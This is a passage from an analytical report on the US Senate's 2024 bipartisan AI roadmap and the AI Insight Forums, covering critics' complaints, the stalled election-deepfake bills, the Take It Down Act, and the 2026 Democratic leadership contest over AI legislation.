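If Congress had followed the roadmap exactly, AI developers would have faced very few new duties. The clearest would have come from the privacy law, which would have applied to every company that handles personal data. The legislation on child sexual abuse material would also have been legally binding. Other duties were conditional. The roadmap asked committees to consider making companies take "reasonable steps" to protect children when they design products, and it called for requirements such as testing on high-risk uses of AI "if necessary".

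The roadmap's section on AI risks encourages companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fail industry standards. This is voluntary, and the industry sets the standards. Schumer's first plan, in April 2023, would have required companies to let independent experts test every system before its release. In May 2024, the four senators instead asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when testing before release should be compulsory.

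The roadmap's introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the dangers of AI, though Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that the roadmap did not mention extinction risks. The recommendations only ask committees to define AGI, judge how likely and how dangerous it is, and then develop a policy. The senators were passing on to committees the question Schumer had asked his guests in December.

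### The complaint about harms

Civil society critics objected mainly that the roadmap named a definite sum for research but used vague language about people whom AI already harms. According to Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, the word "bias" appears only three times in the roadmap, twice in the appendix and once in a sentence acknowledging that "some have concerns" about it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that organizations had brought "mountains of evidence" to the forums. One of his examples was tenant-screening software that wrongly matches applicants with the criminal or eviction records of people with similar names.

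Several forum guests agreed. Damon Hewitt, head of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, said the roadmap mentioned civil rights issues briefly but recommended nothing substantive on them. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Roll Call that it focused almost entirely on investment that would strengthen Big Tech, though in another statement she called it "a first small step". Rumman Chowdhury objected that it did not address AI in criminal justice or apps that track women's health. One recommendation on law enforcement would expand the use of data analytics to fight drug trafficking.

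Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had found the first forum's show of hands useful, now said he felt "betrayed", according to *Senate AI group punts on regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024). He complained that the senators favored narrow technical work even though many participants had stressed research on how AI affects society.

On May 20, AI Now, EPIC, Color Of Change and ten other groups responded to the roadmap with a shadow report. They thought it "futile" to analyze the roadmap closely and instead set out their own agenda under eleven headings, with links to 206 sources. They wanted legal limits on data collection, proof that AI products work as their makers claim, decision-making power for workers, and stronger enforcement of competition law. They drafted no provisions, but they wanted enforceable laws to achieve these goals. In a separate statement, AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, also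 wanted companies to demonstrate that products are safe before releasing them, as Stuart Russell had proposed at the eighth forum. The directors feared that the research money would further strengthen the companies that supply computing power.

The shadow report overstates some of the omissions. Its contributors said the senators entirely left out AI's environmental impact, but the roadmap asks a federal agency to survey data centers' energy use and asks committees to help keep energy costs down. Still, the senators discussed energy in terms of price and competition with China, not emissions.

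The complaint about concentrated power is stronger. In June 2023, Schumer said he did not want two or three companies to dominate AI. The roadmap recommends help for startups, shared computing for researchers and a study of laws that affect companies' ability to compete, but no action against a dominant company.

### The senators' defense

One of Schumer's two main answers was that committees write the laws, so the roadmap was meant to "supplement, not supplant" their work. Lazzaro found this hard to reconcile with the group's reason for existing, because the senators had said AI was too broad for any single committee and then, after a year, sent it back to the committees.

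Schumer's other answer was that nothing passes the Senate without compromise, and that getting nothing done would be worse. The roadmap's wording partly supports him. On the day of its release, he told the Senate that many large AI systems "have bias built into them", while the roadmap he had signed with two Republicans attributes that concern to "some". The group's search for consensus also favored spending, because guests who fought over licensing or copyright had little reason to oppose research money, while almost any rule would have had an opponent among them.

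But the need for compromise does not explain why the senators passed over ideas that already had support from both parties. They asked whether the country needed a law on digital replicas without mentioning the NO FAKES Act. They also did not name the three bipartisan election bills, which Schumer strongly supported. They did endorse particular bills, but only ones about money or information.

Business groups were pleased. BSA, a trade association for software companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, welcomed the emphasis on innovation and the call for a privacy law, the main recommendation that would bind its members. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that the roadmap did not propose a single AI agency. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* counted it as good news that the senators, unlike the European Union, had imposed no new rules.

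Some observers took a middle view. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group whose president had been a forum guest, called the roadmap an important step forward but also supported many of the shadow report's goals. Chowdhury had expected little from a guidance document that a bipartisan group wrote in an election year.

### Too fast to regulate?

Schumer gave a further reason in a New York Times interview that Lazzaro quotes: "It's very hard to do regulations because AI is changing too quickly." He added that the group had not wanted to rush. A year earlier, the speed of AI's change had been his main argument for acting. In his June 2023 speech, he warned that if Congress relied on ordinary hearings, AI would have "evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted.

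The two positions are closer than they look. Schumer had already called AI a difficult issue in May 2023 because it was moving so quickly, according to a report that Michigan Public carried. In a floor speech that month, he said Congress had to move fast but not so fast that it passed flawed laws. He still argued for urgency in 2024, telling the Senate on the day the roadmap came out that "the longer we wait, the bigger the gap becomes".

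AI changes quickly, so technical details written into a statute may soon be out of date. But Congress can set a general duty in the statute and leave the details to an agency, which can update them, so the speed of change is a weak reason to have no statute. The senators knew this, since their own section on risk recommends rules that follow the latest research on what AI systems can do and "allow for regular updates".

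## Did the forums and the roadmap help or delay AI legislation?

In June 2023, Schumer said that AI legislation would take months, not years. That Congress had about 18 months left, after which its unfinished bills would expire. It ended in January 2025 without passing any of the main rules for AI companies that the forums had debated.

The senators gave up early on a single large bill. In January 2024, Todd Young said the Senate would pursue several smaller bills, according to The Washington Times (2024). After the roadmap came out, Schumer met with committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the floor, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

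Senate committees did act on AI bills. The Rules Committee approved three election bills on the day the roadmap came out. On July 31, the Commerce and Homeland Security committees marked up more AI bills, which Schumer praised in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. The Commerce bills included the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given NIST's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, and the VET AI Act, on outside audits of AI systems.

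Neither became law. Axios (2024) reported in December that a few Senate Republicans had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation, even though bills like the Future of AI Innovation Act had support from both parties and from industry. One was Ted Cruz of Texas, the incoming Commerce chair, who saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee he had tried to replace the Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him.

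The full Senate did pass two bills about sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. Schumer brought it up himself on July 23, 2024, and nobody objected, according to the Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024). The Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime, passed the Senate that December. The House passed neither bill before the Congress ended, but the Take It Down Act became law in 2025.

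| What the roadmap asked for | Where it stands in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| At least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI | Far short; federal AI research spending was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| A national pool of computing power and data for researchers (CREATE AI Act) | The bill died with the 2023–24 Congress; the National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 without it |
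| A federal privacy law | Not passed |
| Legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Partly done; the Take It Down Act covers sexual deepfakes of real children |
| A framework for deciding when developers must test AI before release | Not passed; several bills are pending |
| Labels and other protections for AI election content | No federal law |
| A look at whether to require explainability | No requirement |

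### The election bills

Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act on September 12, 2023, the day before the first forum, according to Tech Policy Press' *Protect Elections From Deceptive AI Act*. The bill would ban people from distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. Josh Hawley was the lead Republican, and Susan Collins of Maine also sponsored it. Klobuchar later wrote a second bill with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, to require disclaimers on political ads substantially generated by AI.

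Klobuchar later argued for legislation by telling the Senate that guests at the fifth forum, in November 2023, had agreed on the need for a federal law. But she credited a public hearing of the Rules Committee, which she chaired, for a change to the legislative text that exempted minor edits such as cropping and color correction.

At the committee's markup in May 2024, Klobuchar offered to work through any specific concerns so that the bills could pass "in the next few months", according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, urged Schumer to bring the bills to the floor as quickly as possible.

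The two bills reached the floor on July 31, eleven weeks later. Schumer backed both and said they reflected some of the roadmap's good ideas, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But the deepfake ban, at least, was eight months older than the roadmap. Klobuchar then asked for unanimous consent to pass each bill. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, objected both times.

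In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), Fischer objected that the deepfake ban was too broad, would catch ads made with common editing programs, and would discourage protected speech because its terms were vague. Klobuchar had already pointed out that the bill exempted parody, satire and news reporting. Fischer's summary also left out the requirement that the content be deceptive. Her constitutional worry was reasonable, though. In October 2024, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* blocked, on free-speech grounds, much of a California law against election deepfakes.

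Fischer had a weaker case against the disclaimers. She compared the disclaimer bill to the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, two failed bills on political advertising, and said it would put the same burdens on speech. Klobuchar had already told the Senate that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws and that eight states, including Florida and Utah, required such disclaimers.

One objection was enough to block the bills, so the attempt did not show how many senators supported them. To get around Fischer's objection, Schumer would have needed 60 votes to end debate. The 51 Democrats and independents plus Hawley and Collins would have made 53 for the deepfake ban, so he would have had to find about seven more Republicans and use several days of floor time. Klobuchar hoped to try again in the fall. The Senate never held a recorded vote on either bill, and both expired in January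 2025.

### The Take It Down Act

Klobuchar was also the lead Democrat on the Take It Down Act, which Cruz, a Republican, introduced in June 2024. The Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, the same day Fischer blocked the election bills. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December and again in February 2025. The House then passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

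The forums probably had little to do with this. In the roadmap, the four senators mentioned only in passing that they supported considering legislation on such images, and none of the nine forums was about them. The bill had better-known sources of support, including teenage victims who spoke publicly and Melania Trump, the president's wife. It also had a sponsor who was blocking other AI bills. It places duties on people who publish the images and on platforms that host them, so developers had little reason to fight it.

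Both of Klobuchar's efforts had Republican sponsors and expert advice. Their outcomes differed because no senator was willing to object to a ban on sexual deepfakes, while rules for political ads revived an old partisan fight over campaign speech that more forums would not have settled.

### Delay, a walkout or a divided Congress?

Critics of the forums blame both their secrecy and the time they took. In June 2023, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked Schumer to hold public hearings instead. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that holding the forums in private contributed to the failure, because the press and the public did not understand the proposals or the need to act.

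This argument fits the election bills poorly because they had a public hearing, markup and floor request. The public was also worried. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. The share had already reached 52% in 2023, before the forums could have affected it. Since then, that worry may have come to matter more in elections. They also cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters in the 2026 midterms called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

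The complaint about time is more convincing. Almost 11 of Schumer's 18 months had passed before the roadmap came out, and Axios (2024) warned that day that few chances were left for floor votes and that the election could derail the plan. It took eight months for Klobuchar's deepfake ban to get a markup, which happened the same day the roadmap came out. Committees may have been waiting for Schumer's group, but Klobuchar may also have needed the time to negotiate the text.

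A related charge is that Schumer kept good bills from getting a vote. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) and 12 other organizations made this charge in an August 2025 letter. Their examples are older technology and privacy bills. In early 2022, the Judiciary Committee approved one on app stores by 20 to 2 and another on large platforms that favor their own products by 16 to 6. Schumer said he lacked the votes to pass them, while senators including Hawley, Chuck Grassley and Lindsey Graham said the votes were there. The letter gives reason to distrust Schumer's vote counts, but it does not identify an AI bill that he held back.

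Demand Progress argued that big technology companies tend to lose when votes are public. Its main evidence was the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on July 1, 2025, to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill the House had passed. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that the ban had split Republicans for weeks. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a compromise with Cruz, but she abandoned it and joined Maria Cantwell on the amendment to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

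That result makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. At least four Republicans had publicly opposed the ban by the night before the vote. With the 47 Democrats and independents, they made a majority of 51, so the remaining Republicans would have gained little by supporting it. Senators can also agree to let states regulate AI without agreeing on any federal rule. The vote is good evidence that the industry could not stop state laws in this way, but little evidence of whether 60 senators would have supported an AI bill in 2024.

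In December 2024, Schumer told the Senate that the two parties had reached significant compromises and that House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to try to finish legislation that year. He said Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the November elections (Congressional Record, 2024). He thanked Young and Rounds, and later in the speech blamed a "handful" of Republicans.

Schumer's claim that a handful of Republicans objected is easier to believe than his claim that Republicans walked away from compromises after Trump won. Cruz and Fischer had made their objections by July, before the election. The Senate passed Cruz's own bill on sexual deepfakes one week before Schumer's speech, so Republicans had not abandoned AI legislation altogether. Schumer did not say what the compromises were. If they existed, his account and the critics' complaint about delay could both be true, because a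 deal reached in the spring would not have depended on who won in November.

Congress was also divided, with Republicans controlling the House. In September 2023, Speaker Kevin McCarthy opposed a new AI agency, and Congress faced a possible government shutdown and an impeachment inquiry (KUNC, 2023). But split control can't be the whole explanation, because the bills on app stores and large platforms died in 2022, when Democrats held both chambers and the White House. In both cases, the Senate's 60-vote threshold applied and Schumer was reluctant to test it.

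The next Congress held no forums, so it offers a comparison, though a rough one because Republicans controlled both chambers. In September 2026, senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026), and by the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

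Democrats were also divided in June between those who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

So a second Congress failed without any forums and under much more pressure to act. The forums seem to have taken up time rather than been the main obstacle, though I may be wrong if Republican control alone explains the second failure.

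Some missing evidence could settle more of the dispute. Messages between Schumer's office and committee chairs from late 2023 would show whether the chairs held back finished bills to wait for the roadmap. Drafts from the fall of 2024 would support Schumer if they showed that Republicans had accepted a text before the election and dropped it afterwards. A recorded vote to end debate on a bipartisan AI bill would help most. If the bill got 60 votes, critics would have a strong case that Schumer should have tried sooner. If it fell well short, the Senate's rules and the disagreement between the parties would better explain the delay.

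### The 2026 leadership contest

By September 2026, Schumer was minority leader and could not schedule votes. That month he asked the Trump administration to give all senators a classified briefing on how it was testing powerful AI models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He had also arranged a classified AI briefing in 2023, but this time he was asking the administration to account for specific policies.

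Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland entered the race for majority leader on November 12. A week later, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, whose VET AI Act had failed to pass in 2024, wrote to both candidates that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI. Hickenlooper (2026) wanted a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI systems, address cyberattacks and biological threats, and hold companies accountable. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves without human control.

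Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI, a special Senate committee that would work alongside the existing ones. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for one in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

Van Hollen made AI central to his campaign. On the day of Hickenlooper's letter he said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks, and promised to change procedures that let bills languish when powerful companies oppose them, according to Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*. His written reply to Hickenlooper had three parts, as Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported:

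- Bring bipartisan AI bills to the floor, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers.
- Create a bipartisan joint committee, with members from both the House and the Senate, to hear experts and develop further legislation.
- Give existing committees a stronger role in overseeing the AI industry.

He also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995.

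A joint committee would do much of what Schumer's working group did, and it could take just as long. Van Hollen's plan reduces the risk of delay because it would advance existing bills at the same time. A select committee could address Hickok and Rotenberg's complaint if it met in public, and Hickenlooper wanted it to keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. But neither committee would lower the number of votes needed to end debate.

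Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that the senator had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs and other members on an ambitious AI agenda, aimed at comprehensive legislation, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. In 2023, Schumer had started with two Republican partners and insisted that everything be bipartisan, but the spokesperson mentioned only work among Democrats. Working within one party may well be faster, but Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans to end debate.

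Schumer defeated Van Hollen to remain Democratic leader on December 1, by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). It is hard to interpret the result as a judgment on his AI record. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported that he and Van Hollen agreed on most issues and that senators were also weighing Schumer's long tenure, his campaign strategy and their own chances of promotion. Peter Welch, who in 2023 had proposed a federal agency with power over AI, voted for Van Hollen, but said he was responding to Vermonters who wanted change, according to Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*.

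Three major proposals for regulating the most capable AI systems were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Schumer's framework despite the similar name. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act had Republican support, from a single backer. Bills that do not pass by January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.
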